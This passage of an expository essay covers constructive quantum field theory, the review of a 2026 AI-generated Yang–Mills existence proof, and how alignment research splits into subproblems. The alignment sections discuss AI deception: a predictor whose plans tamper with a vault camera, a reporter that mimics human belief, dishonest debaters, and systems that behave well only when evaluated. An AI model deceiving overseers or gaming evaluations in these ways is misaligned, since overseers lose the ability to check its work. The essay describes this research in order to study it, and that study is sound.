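whose average in the free field is zero. But this new term can be as low as −6c², which tends to minus infinity, so e^(−A) might become infinite. Edward Nelson showed in 1966 that it does not. For a given grid, the interaction energy in a box of unit area is at least −6λc², or minus a constant times the square of log(1/a). Refining that grid further lowers the energy by more than 1 only with a probability below about e^(−1/aᵖ) for some positive p. A very low energy therefore requires a very fine grid and has a probability so small that it outweighs the large factor e^(6λc²).

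James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe constructed the theory without a box in a series of papers that began in 1968. With Thomas Spencer, they proved in 1974 that when the interaction is weak, the theory satisfies all of Wightman's axioms and has a mass gap, meaning that its particles cannot have arbitrarily small mass. They divided the plane into squares and showed that the dependence between the fields in two squares falls exponentially with the distance between them. Osterwalder and Roland Sénéor proved in 1976 that the particles scatter off one another.

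In three dimensions, one has to make the subtraction above and also change the mass by an amount that grows like λ² log(1/a). The interacting field then differs so much from the free one that some event has probability 1 for one and probability 0 for the other. Glimm and Jaffe showed in 1973 that the energy in a box is bounded below. Joel Feldman and Osterwalder, and independently Jacques Magnen and Sénéor, completed the proof in 1976 for the case when the interaction is weak. More recent, shorter proofs obtain the random field as the long-run state of an equation with random noise. Martin Hairer had shown how to interpret this equation.

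### Why four dimensions are harder

A rough count explains the role of the dimension. At a distance ℓ, the strength of the interaction is λℓ^(4−d). In two and three dimensions it vanishes at short distances, so a sufficiently fine grid looks almost free. In four dimensions the power is zero, and the outcome depends on a slower effect. According to physicists' calculations, the interaction that remains at a large distance L is at most about

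2π² / (9 log(L/a))

however strong it is on the grid. As a tends to zero, so does this bound.

In 2021, Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin confirmed this expectation by publishing a proof that every continuum limit of the φ⁴ grid model in four dimensions is Gaussian and therefore has no interaction. Aizenman and Jürg Fröhlich had proved this for more than four dimensions around 1981.

The proof measures interaction by the average product of the field's values at four points, minus the part that pair averages account for. In the closely related Ising model, where the field is 1 or −1 at each grid point, the size of this difference is twice the product of two pair averages times the probability that two random clusters meet, one connecting the first two points and the other connecting the remaining two. Such clusters are about two-dimensional, like a Brownian path, so in more than four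 dimensions they typically miss each other. Four is the borderline case. Aizenman and Duminil-Copin showed that if two clusters meet, they usually meet many times, at many different scales. Since the average number of meetings stays bounded, the probability of any meeting must tend to zero.

The theorem covers limits of one family of grid models, so it does not rule out every possible construction of a φ⁴ theory. It also matters less for practical physics than it might seem, because the logarithm grows so slowly. If L is the size of a proton and a is 10⁻³⁵ metres, about the shortest distance physicists usually consider, the bound is still about 0.05. The Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass, has a φ⁴ term of roughly 0.03 in the same notation, which is below the bound. It can work well as long as the grid is not made infinitely fine. Wightman's axioms require that limit, because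 they allow averages over arbitrarily small regions.

### Yang–Mills theory

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed a different kind of field in 1954. On a grid, it assigns to each link between neighbouring points a matrix from a fixed group, for example SU(3) for the strong force. Going round a small square of the grid and multiplying the four matrices gives a matrix U, and the probability density, which Kenneth Wilson wrote down in 1974, is proportional to

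exp( (2/g²) Σ Re tr U )

with the sum over all squares. A small g makes each U stay close to the identity matrix. If the matrices are just complex numbers, their order does not matter, and in the continuum the result is electromagnetism, in which light does not act on light. For larger matrices the order does matter, and the field acts on itself. Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, compares beams of light, which cross without disturbing each other, with streams of liquid that form eddies where they meet.

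This self-interaction becomes weaker at short distances, the reverse of what happens in φ⁴ theory. David Gross and Frank Wilczek, and independently David Politzer, discovered this in 1973 and later received a Nobel Prize for it. For SU(3), the strength on a grid with spacing a has to follow

1/g² ≈ (11/8π²) log(1/(aΛ))

where 1/Λ is a fixed length comparable to the size of a proton. As a shrinks, g tends to zero, so a fine grid again looks almost free, and mathematicians could hope to control the limit. Tadeusz Bałaban took this a long way in the 1980s. In a box of fixed size, he obtained bounds on the total weight of all fields that hold however fine the grid becomes. He did not construct the averages of the limiting theory.

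In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the remaining problem one of its million-dollar problems, with Jaffe and Witten's text as the official description. The problem is to prove that a quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four-dimensional space for every compact simple gauge group and has a mass gap. The theory must satisfy axioms at least as strong as Wightman's or Osterwalder and Schrader's. Few people worked on it. 4 gravitons reports that colleagues considered the problem too difficult and not urgent enough to build a career on.

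### The proof of October 2026 and its review

OpenAI announced an existence proof on 26 October 2026. The announcement covered three claims in physics, which DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) lists in order of ambition: pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains only the field itself; quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks; and a unified theory meant to include the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and forces except gravity. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge were working on Yang–Mills theory with AI models at almost the same time. By OpenAI's timeline, its result came before they posted their unfinished work.

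OpenAI gave the proof to Gross instead of publishing it, and he formed a committee with Michael Douglas, Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe had helped to build the first interacting theories and to write the Clay problem, and Douglas had followed progress on it for twenty years. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, issued by the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, describes the existence of Yang–Mills theory as a subproblem of the larger claim about chromodynamics and the Standard Model. The committee began with this subproblem and announced that it would check the proof before distributing it.

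The proof existed in two forms, an informal text and a version in Lean. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the informal text ran to 1,147 pages and that the committee planned to release the Lean version first. In its second statement, dated 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee explained that it was comparing the definitions and theorem statement in Lean with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean version with the informal text.

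A person still has to do this part, because Lean checks only that a proof establishes the theorem as written. For example, a theorem stating only that some random field satisfies the Osterwalder–Schrader conditions is easy to prove, because the free field does. A theorem about Yang–Mills theory must also connect the field it constructs with Yang and Mills's matrices. Jaffe and Witten's description therefore also requires quantum fields that correspond to the natural quantities of the classical theory, and averages that behave at short distances as Gross, Wilczek and Politzer's calculation predicts.

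The committee released the Lean proof and its assessment on 10 November. Antipov describes the assessment as positive, with several questions still open. The committee set out the reservations in its fourth statement, on 25 November. Douglas and colleagues found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on.

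The weakness was therefore in the theorem OpenAI had chosen to state, and the construction was good enough to prove a stronger one. The existence of pure Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions is now proved, and a committee with the right expertise has confirmed that the proof is about the right theory. The missing credit does not affect this result, but it makes the proof harder to understand, since references would show readers which of its more than a thousand pages are new and which parts specialists have already examined.

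Many mathematicians objected to the secrecy. According to 4 gravitons, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence wanted the result released at once, so that everybody had a fair chance to study and use it. Douglas and colleagues replied that a group asked to publish such material should hold it for a short, fixed period, then release it with an account of what it establishes. The weakness of the theorem partly supports their position, because early readers of the Lean file might have thought it proved more than it did. But outsiders could also have found the gap themselves, perhaps sooner. The committee decided that a group should not set the rules for its own delays. It has called for an open discussion, preferably under a professional society, and will not hold anything back before that takes place.

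### The missing mass gap

The proof does not establish a mass gap, so nobody has won the prize. In a theory with a mass gap Δ, every state other than the vacuum has an energy of at least Δ, and correlations between distant fields decay as e^(−Δ|τ|), just as they decay as e^(−m|τ|) for the oscillator. Simulations of the strong force without quarks give a gap of about 1.7 × 10⁹ electronvolts, nearly twice the mass of a proton. The lightest particle in this theory is a glueball, a bound state of gluons, which are individually massless.

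Yang already saw the question of mass as the theory's weak point in 1954. In a 2019 interview retold by DoNews, he recalled that the theory seemed to require charged particles without mass, which nobody had ever seen. Wolfgang Pauli had found similar equations earlier but did not publish them because of this problem. Yang and Mills published anyway, partly because they found the theory so beautiful. A proof of the mass gap would remove the objection for the strong force by showing that the massless particles suggested by the equations never appear on their own.

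The gap is out of reach of the physicists' series. Solving the formula for g above gives

Λ ≈ (1/a) e^(−8π²/(11g²))

and Δ is a fixed multiple of Λ. Like e^(−1/λ), this function has a series in powers of g whose terms are all zero. On a coarse grid, where g is large, Osterwalder and Erhard Seiler proved in 1978 that averages do fall off exponentially. But the continuum limit needs a small g, and nobody has carried the result over. Existence and the mass gap also depend on different distances. The field has to behave well on very fine grids for the theory to exist, whereas the gap concerns distances of about the size of a proton and more, where the interaction is strong.

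### Quarks and the Standard Model

On 25 November the committee released all the remaining material from OpenAI as received. Douglas and colleagues marked each item as unassessed, listed the problems they already knew of, and stressed that releasing the material was not an endorsement. The claims about quantum chromodynamics and the Standard Model therefore remain unassessed, and the experience with pure Yang–Mills theory suggests treating them with some care. Where there is a Lean proof, its steps are correct, but the committee has yet to check whether the theorems match the claims in the announcement.

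The claim about the Standard Model has drawn the sharpest criticism. OpenAI described a construction based on the group SU(5) as a unified completion of the Standard Model. A critic quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon replied that the construction has no Higgs field and no symmetry breaking, and so has nothing to do with the Standard Model.

The SU(5) theory that Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed in 1974 shows why these ingredients matter. It has 24 kinds of force-carrying particles, while the Standard Model has 12. An additional field gives the other 12 such large masses that no experiment could have produced them, and the Higgs field then gives mass to the carriers of the weak force. Without both fields, the theory has too many forces and, as far as anyone can tell from its equations, the wrong masses. "Nothing to do with" may be too strong, because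 the construction can still have the same quarks and electrons as the Standard Model. But the critic's main point seems right, and a completion of the Standard Model ought to contain the Higgs particle, which physicists discovered in 2012.

A plausible reason for leaving these fields out is that a Yang–Mills field with only a few kinds of quarks and electrons becomes free at short distances, which makes the limit manageable. Adding the Higgs field, which has a φ⁴ term, brings back the kind of difficulty that Aizenman and Duminil-Copin found. The electric charge in the Standard Model also grows at short distances, and one motive for a larger group such as SU(5) is to prevent this.

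Craig's proposal of October 2026 concerns an earlier step, defining the Standard Model on a grid at all. The weak force acts only on left-handed particles, those that spin in one sense about their direction of motion. A grid spoils this distinction. The natural replacement for the derivative of a wave e^(ikx) is

(e^(ik(x+a)) − e^(ik(x−a))) / 2a = (i sin(ka)/a) e^(ikx)

For small k this is close to the correct value, ike^(ikx). But sin(ka) is also zero at k = π/a, and it decreases there, whereas it increases near k = 0. The grid therefore contains a second particle that behaves like the first with its handedness reversed, and the weak force would act on it too. Physicists call this the doubling problem.

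Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger found a way to keep only the left-handed particles. Their method makes the probability weight a complex number with a known size but an undetermined phase, and choosing the phase consistently for the whole Standard Model remained an open problem for more than 25 years. Craig had a strategy but could not prove that it worked in every case he needed. GPT-6 Astra led the work on the detailed proof. OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, in which Craig describes the work, calls the result a "candidate" definition. If accepted, it would define the theory only at a fixed grid spacing, and the Higgs field and the electric charge would still be obstacles to reducing the spacing to zero.

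### Gravity

Gravity is the only known force outside Yang–Mills theory, and physicists have no agreed quantum theory of it. If they treat Einstein's equations like other field equations and expand them in a series, the interaction's strength at energy E is about (E/E_P)², where E_P is 1.2 × 10²⁸ electronvolts. At the largest particle accelerator this is about 10⁻³⁰, so the first terms are more than accurate enough, but no experiment can test them. At energies near E_P the series is useless. Its higher orders also produce new kinds of infinite terms, as Marc Goroff and Augusto Sagnotti confirmed in 1985 for gravity without matter, and each kind requires another constant that would have to be measured.

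The axioms do not fit gravity either. Wightman's condition on φ(x) and φ(y) requires knowing in advance whether light can travel between x and y. In general relativity the gravitational field determines where light can go, so if that field were quantum, this would be uncertain. The axioms also rely on shifts and changes of velocity, which have their usual meaning only in flat spacetime. The route through random fields has a further problem because, for gravity, stretching and shrinking distances rapidly from place to place can make A as negative as one likes, so e^(−A) gives the greatest weight to the geometries that vary most sharply.

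Mathematicians have made progress in special cases. They have axioms for quantum fields on a fixed curved background, where gravity affects the fields but the fields do not affect gravity. In 2016, François David, Antti Kupiainen, Rémi Rhodes and Vincent Vargas constructed a two-dimensional random geometry that physicists had used as a model of quantum gravity since the 1980s. Juan Maldacena conjectured in 1997 that a theory of gravity in a certain negatively curved universe, unlike our own, is equivalent to a relative of Yang–Mills theory on its boundary. If somebody constructed the boundary theory rigorously, it could serve as a definition of the gravity theory.

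4 gravitons expresses the hope that axioms could settle some long-running disputes. String theorists believe that their different theories are parts of a single theory, and critics doubt it. Researchers in loop quantum gravity believe that their theory can produce a smooth space like ours, while others expect it to crumple up. Proponents of asymptotic safety think that gravity becomes well behaved at high energies, and others find the evidence too thin. These disputes are about what follows from a theory, so a proof could end them if the theory had axioms. Deciding which theory is true of the world would still take experiments. It is also unclear whether anyone can write the axioms down yet, since 4 gravitons calls quantum gravity "a question of which bullets you're willing to bite", and the rival schools have made different choices.

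## Splitting an open-ended goal into subproblems, from Hilbert's sixth to AI alignment

Hilbert began his 1900 lecture with advice on choosing problems. He said a good problem should be clear enough to explain to the first person you meet in the street. It should also be hard enough to attract mathematicians, but not so hard that they can make no progress. He admitted that we can rarely judge a problem's value in advance, because it depends on what science gains from it. Fermat's last theorem looked like a curiosity, but Ernst Kummer's attempts to prove it led him to ideal numbers, on which much of modern number theory rests.

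Hilbert recommended that mathematicians who are stuck on a problem look for easier ones. He suspected that most failures occur because simpler problems remain unsolved or only partly solved, and he wanted those solved with concepts "capable of generalization". He also accepted a proof of impossibility as a solution. After many failures to build a perpetual motion machine, physicists asked what relations must hold between the forces of nature if no such machine can exist, and this led them to the conservation of energy.

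The sixth problem falls short of Hilbert's own standard of clarity, and people still answer different versions of it. *From Reversible Quantum Dynamics to Statistical Probability* (2026) argues that the problem's physical content should not stay fixed at the frontier of physics in 1900, and offers a solution that starts from quantum mechanics. *Hilbert's Sixth Problem and Soft Logic* (2026) interprets half of the problem as a request for a geometric framework for physical laws, which Hilbert's text does not ask for, and proposes to build that framework using a new kind of logic. Hilbert set no general test of success for the sixth problem, so such changes are harder to reject than a proof of Fermat's last theorem that changed the equation. Other problems on his list have the same trouble. According to the Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026), mathematicians often resolve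 one of his questions in one context while it stays open in others.

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, studied goals of this kind. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, calls a problem well structured to the extent that it has:

- a definite test for any proposed solution, which a machine could apply;
- a way to represent the starting point, the goal and everything in between;
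- a way to represent the possible moves;
- a way to represent whatever the solver may learn along the way;
- an accurate account of what each move does in the outside world, if the problem concerns the outside world;
- all of this with a practicable amount of computing.

Few problems meet these conditions. In chess, the best move has an exact definition, but nobody can compute it, so a program picks the move with the highest approximate score, which may lose the game.

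Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client cannot say in advance which designs would be acceptable, but the architect can divide the task into a floor plan, a structure, a heating system and so on. Each part has checkable requirements, such as keeping the rooms at 70 °F when it is −5 °F outside. So the architect is always working on a fairly well-structured problem, even though the whole job is not well structured. The danger is that a later decision undoes an earlier solution after everybody has forgotten the reasons for that solution. Simon also quotes an official's account of how the British navy designed a battleship. Some fourteen departments each had a clear task, but towards the end they found that their requirements overlapped and had to hold conferences to agree on compromises. Simon advises choosing parts that depend on one another as little as possible.

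He also thought that much of the work on a problem goes into giving it a structure. The sixth problem is a good example, since Grad's choice of scaling had to come before any derivation.

### Four tests from the history of the sixth problem

Neither Hilbert nor Simon explains how to tell whether solving part of a problem brings the whole any closer to being solved. The history of the sixth problem suggests four tests, though nobody who took part in it stated them as rules.

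- The subproblem has a definite answer. Grad's scaling turned Hilbert's "limiting processes" into a statement that one could prove or refute.
- The result meets the needs of the next step. Lanford's theorem did not, because it covers too short a time for a gas to behave as a fluid.
- The goal needs the result, or the result rules out a route to the goal. Aizenman and Duminil-Copin ruled one out when they proved that the φ⁴ grid model in four dimensions loses its interaction in the continuum limit.
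- The statement proved is the one that people wanted. OpenAI's September 2026 blow-up used an outside force, which the Clay Institute's wording allowed but most experts had not had in mind.

One can check whether a question has a definite answer before starting work. The other tests are harder to apply in advance, and a failure can be temporary. Lanford's theorem failed the second test for 49 years, until Deng, Hani and Ma removed its time limit. Checking the statement can also require expert review after the proof exists, as it did for Yang–Mills theory.

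### How researchers have divided alignment

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Like the axiomatization of physics, it has no agreed description of a finished answer. In a neighbouring field, *The most important unsolved problems in ethics* notes that anyone who worked on a Hilbert problem was doing respectable mathematics, and that moral philosophy unfortunately has no such list. That comparison concerns all 23 problems, not the sixth in particular. The comparisons below between the sixth problem and alignment are inferences unless attributed to someone.

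*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, is an early list of subproblems, illustrated with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it, or cover up a mess so that its camera no longer detects it. Its owner cannot check every decision about what to throw away. While learning, it might put a wet mop into an electrical socket, and habits that are safe in an office might be dangerous in a factory. Each example stands for a general problem, and the paper suggests small experiments for each problem. In one experiment, a program has to push a block across a room full of vases, and it succeeds if it does so without breaking any, even though nobody has told it to avoid them.

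*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues (2021), has four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of a system's surroundings. Under robustness, an AIhub summary shows rare situations that could confuse a self-driving car, such as an ambulance in front of a green light. Progress on such a problem mostly means scoring better on a collection of unusual inputs.

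Both lists predate ChatGPT, and newer agendas focus more on systems that may be more capable than the people who supervise them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two lines of defence. The first is to train a model that does what people intend, using AI to help people judge its work. The second is to monitor and restrict the model so that it cannot do severe harm even if the training has failed. The goal is a well-supported argument that severe harm is unlikely, which is less than a complete solution to alignment.

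The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a similar division in *Our priority research areas*, between stopping AI systems from taking dangerous actions that they attempt and designing systems that do not attempt them. The document then sorts the questions by academic discipline so that specialists can find those in their own field. AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund that has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Sorting by discipline is a sensible way to recruit people, which Hilbert's list also did, but it does not explain how an economist's result would fit together with a computer scientist's.

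AISI's own alignment team handles this better. It first sketches a complete argument that some system is safe, then looks for gaps. One sketch concerns debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other and honesty is supposed to be the winning strategy. A known gap is that a dishonest debater may produce an argument so long and tangled that its opponent cannot find the flaw. Closing this gap is a subproblem, and the sketch shows where the result would fit in the safety argument. The team aims to prove that a system will meet its specification given enough data and training, and to find evidence that real training comes close to that ideal.

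Other projects choose questions with a clear test. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to pick a problem in familiar language and reduce it to "the simplest interesting case", which is close to Hilbert's advice. A companion collection publishes verdicts on submitted solutions, along with computer-checked proofs in Lean. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let AI systems look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. They count a method as successful if it improves scores on public benchmarks and largely preserves the model's general abilities, and the best methods did both. Simon's chess program is a warning here, because a lower score on a deception benchmark matters only as far as the benchmark measures the kinds of deception people worry about.

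### A vault, a diamond and two reporters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to pose a subproblem that was central to alignment. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a vault that protects a diamond. An AI program, the predictor, takes pictures from a camera in the vault and a planned series of actions by the vault's machinery, and calculates what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and a search picks the actions whose video looks best.

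Some actions might make the video look good by putting a fake picture in front of the camera. If the predictor forecasts this picture correctly, information about the tampering must be somewhere in its calculations. The task is to train a reporter, an additional part that uses this information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

An obvious method is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the right answer, but at least two kinds of reporter would answer all of these correctly. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. For instance, if the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator instead works out what a person would believe after watching the video, so it gives the wrong answer whenever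 the tampering is good enough to fool a person. Training cannot distinguish the two, and if people make mistakes in the training answers, it favours the simulator, which makes the same mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues develop the problem as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible world where that method produces a bad reporter. To keep this manageable, they mostly assume that the predictor and the humans reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of linked quantities with a probability for each link. Real systems are messier, but a good method should also work on a predictor this simple.

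The builder might ask a person to operate the vault and try to fool the others. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws and the operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90. The operator knows the right answer and can supply it for training, so a reporter that imitates the observer will fail. The breaker replies with a reporter that checks for all the flaws a human could think of. This reporter passes training but misses an attack based on facts about transistors that no human knows.

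The builder can then use AI assistants to teach people more science. The breaker objects that training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain the folding to a person. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only a little more computation than the predictor alone. Searching directly for the most accurate description of the world that people could adopt avoids this objection, but the best description may not contain anything that corresponds to "diamond". Another idea is to prefer the simplest reporter, but this fails if the predictor is so complicated that translating it takes a longer program than imitating a human.

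The breaker's cases need not be likely. Christiano and colleagues feared that a method that works on AI systems of human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. They also thought the worst case might be easier to study, because researchers can invent simple examples instead of waiting for experiments. A case still counts only if the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and has the information to answer correctly. The researchers hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem was hard.

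### From the vault to random networks

In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and awarded prizes to 32, but none solved the problem. Later that year, in ARC's follow-up *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano described an alternative to translating the predictor's concepts. One would look for the usual reason why the predictor predicts a picture of a diamond, namely that there is a diamond, and raise an alarm when the same prediction has a different cause. By 2024, ARC had abandoned most of the approaches in the 2021 report, according to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*.

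Finding the reason behind a prediction first requires knowing what counts as an explanation of a neural network. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, describes an attempt to make this measurable by estimating how often a language model will produce some very rare output. The researchers then moved on to simpler networks with random weights and a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, which holds that for any type of network, a calculation based on the network's structure can estimate its average behavior at least as well as running it on random inputs.

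Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, illustrates this with prime factors. Each whole number is given the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the goal is to estimate the average value over all numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. An estimate from a random sample of 1,000 numbers is typically off by about 0.03. Another approach is to assume that the two values are equally common and that different numbers are independent. The estimate then starts at zero, and each number checked moves it by only one part in 2³⁰. The true average is a few hundred-thousandths below zero, so this estimate is roughly a thousand times more accurate than the sample.

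Nobody has proved the independence assumption. Boltzmann's assumption of molecular chaos was similar, and it too gave good predictions long before anyone proved it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) holds that when such an assumption fails, there is always a reason that one can find and add to the calculation. In a gas, recollisions are one such reason. For random networks, ARC's best algorithm also uses cumulants, the measure of correlation that Deng, Hani and Ma used, and calculates them from each layer to the next. On average over the random weights, it needs less computation than sampling to reach a given accuracy. ARC has since started a public contest to improve on the algorithm.

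Paul Christiano, who led the 2021 report, returned to run ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the program, which he gives less than an even chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. If the plan won't work, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

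### How the vault problem fares on the four tests

A convincing counterexample rules out a training method for the 2021 problem, but no method can be confirmed as a solution, because somebody may think of a counterexample later. The word "know" also has no exact definition. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) recalls that the problem made sense philosophically but was hard to turn into experiments on existing models. The matching sampling principle is much more definite. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Heuristic explanations* gives the current target as estimates that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling, and anyone can check whether an algorithm meets it.

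An honest reporter would be immediately useful in the vault, because people could reject any plan that involves tampering. An estimate for a network with random weights is not useful in this way, because nobody deploys such a network. Training puts structure into the weights, much as collisions create correlations among balls that start out independent, and ARC does not yet have a general way to find or use that structure. According to the account of its research, nobody there fully understands even one non-trivial problem of this type. The random-network result resembles Lanford's theorem, which applies only before many correlations have built up.

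It is uncertain whether alignment needs a solution that works in the worst case. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and describes ARC's work as a backup plan for that case. The 2021 report's more valuable contribution is its argument that debate and related methods would leave the vault problem unsolved in the worst case even if they worked perfectly. The argument relies on imagined cases and is much weaker than an impossibility theorem, but it identifies a specific gap for anyone who relies on these methods to fill.

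Christiano and colleagues deliberately limited their problem statement to plain questions about the world, such as where the diamond is, and left borderline cases aside, which seems reasonable. The later work is further from a usable statement. The hope of detecting when a model gives a good-looking answer for the wrong reason is clear in English, but according to the account of ARC's research, nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematical conjecture. Until somebody does, a proof could easily establish something other than what was intended.

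### Do such lists leave out the hard part?

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complains that almost nobody is working on the technical problems that seem most central to him. He thinks directing a very capable AI at any chosen goal at all is harder than choosing the goal. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new areas, but its good behavior will not.

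In another essay that year, he went through several research plans and asked how each would survive this point. He compared the vault problem to monitoring evolving animals by scanning their brains. Researchers might learn to decode the visual cortex of every species up to the apes, then find their tools useless for a species that has invented language and abstract mathematics. A reporter might likewise become unable to interpret the predictor just when the reporter's answers matter most. If the reporter becomes as capable as the predictor, researchers have to explain why it stays honest.

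Christiano replied that it is productive to identify the hardest difficulties one can describe concretely and try to overcome them, even if others will certainly appear later. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objected that the hard part may be describing the problem faithfully, in which case a researcher who works only on clear problems will never reach it. Christiano answered that a difficulty is concrete, in his sense, if one can give examples of it and show how it defeats particular proposals, even if it is not mathematically precise. When many proposals fail at the same point, one has found a real obstacle, but he had not yet seen this for the sudden change that Soares predicts. Wentworth largely accepted the reply. His own rule is to work on obstacles that many different plans would have to overcome, such as understanding how AI systems represent concepts. Such work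 remains useful if any one plan fails.

Some evidence suggests that effort is uneven. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) links 24 research agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and only 6 to the difficulty of building a capable AI that accepts correction. These counts do not measure the quality of the agendas or the relative importance of the two difficulties, and the list of difficulties comes from one school of thought.

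The history of physics supports both sides. Recollisions fit Christiano's view, since mathematicians recognized their importance through repeated failures to prove a precise statement. But Soares could cite liquids as a counterexample. Grad's scaling made only the dilute gas tractable, and some lists now mark the passage from atoms to continua as complete, although Morrey's direct route to dense fluids is still unsolved. Working on a clear subproblem can expose the central difficulty, but it can also lead people to forget what they left out. Such lists would be less misleading if they noted which part of the original goal each entry omits.

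Some critics would make the subproblems less ambitious. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* praised ARC's ideas but would rather see researchers test and improve the assumptions of existing methods than search for a universal theory of how to interpret networks. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda so far.

### Where the comparison with physics fails

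Mathematicians who derived the laws of fluids already knew Newton's laws and Euler's equations, and needed to derive one from the other. Alignment researchers lack both the derivation and a mathematical statement of what they want to derive. ARC's plan requires a mathematical function that scores how good an outcome is, and a proof that a model maximizes this score does not help much if the score is wrong. In the account of ARC's research, the author calls this function the most neglected part of the agenda. The author hopes to rely on what users would conclude after further thought, but an AI could influence those conclusions.

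Alignment may also have a deadline. In physics, 124 years passed between Hilbert's lecture and the removal of Lanford's time limit. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, said in a UK government press release that alignment is not progressing fast enough compared with AI development. Christiano thinks that even a successful effort to slow AI down would probably gain months or years, not decades. A subproblem that would take thirty years may therefore be worthless, even if it does very well on the four tests.

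AI itself may shorten the work, as it did for Navier–Stokes. But the Navier–Stokes problem had an exact statement, and experts still disagreed about whether it was the right one. If proofs become easy to produce, the scarce skill will be choosing what to prove. Christiano doubts that AI will soon be reliable at this kind of conceptual work, because it may produce research that looks good in the short term.

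The AI systems that alignment researchers study also change, while hard spheres obey the same laws as in 1900. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In 2016, Christiano wrote a description of future AI that he still considers accurate for 2026. He expects smaller changes from here to superhuman systems, while Soares expects an abrupt change.

A more basic difference is that an AI system, unlike a gas, can change its behavior because it is being tested. Christiano writes that current AI systems are fully aware when people are evaluating them, and that a system that wanted wide deployment would behave well in every evaluation. ARC therefore refuses to infer a model's untested behavior from its tested behavior. It does allow sampling for facts about the world, such as how often users ask for help with homework. Training has adjusted the model's weights to produce behavior that looks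 good to people, and perhaps fools them, but nothing has adjusted the world in this way.

Partial success is also safer in physics. Lanford's theorem allows exceptional starting states, but this does no harm because a gas almost never starts in one. But if the vault's reporter is wrong about only one plan in a million, a search through a billion plans will come across about a thousand that the reporter gets wrong, and it will choose one of them if that plan's video looks best. AISI's alignment team raises a similar concern about proofs that allow a small rate of error. Such proofs usually treat the errors as random, but a sufficiently capable model might be able to choose where they occur.

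Dividing a system into parts carries a related risk. Simon warned that someone who solves the parts of a problem separately is likely to neglect how they interact. According to the account of ARC's research, no single neuron can deceive anyone, so studying neurons one at a time would make every model seem honest. Deception would come from how the neurons work together. ARC therefore looks for parts that are both simple and independent of one another, so that they cannot combine to produce a harmful result that no part shows by itself.
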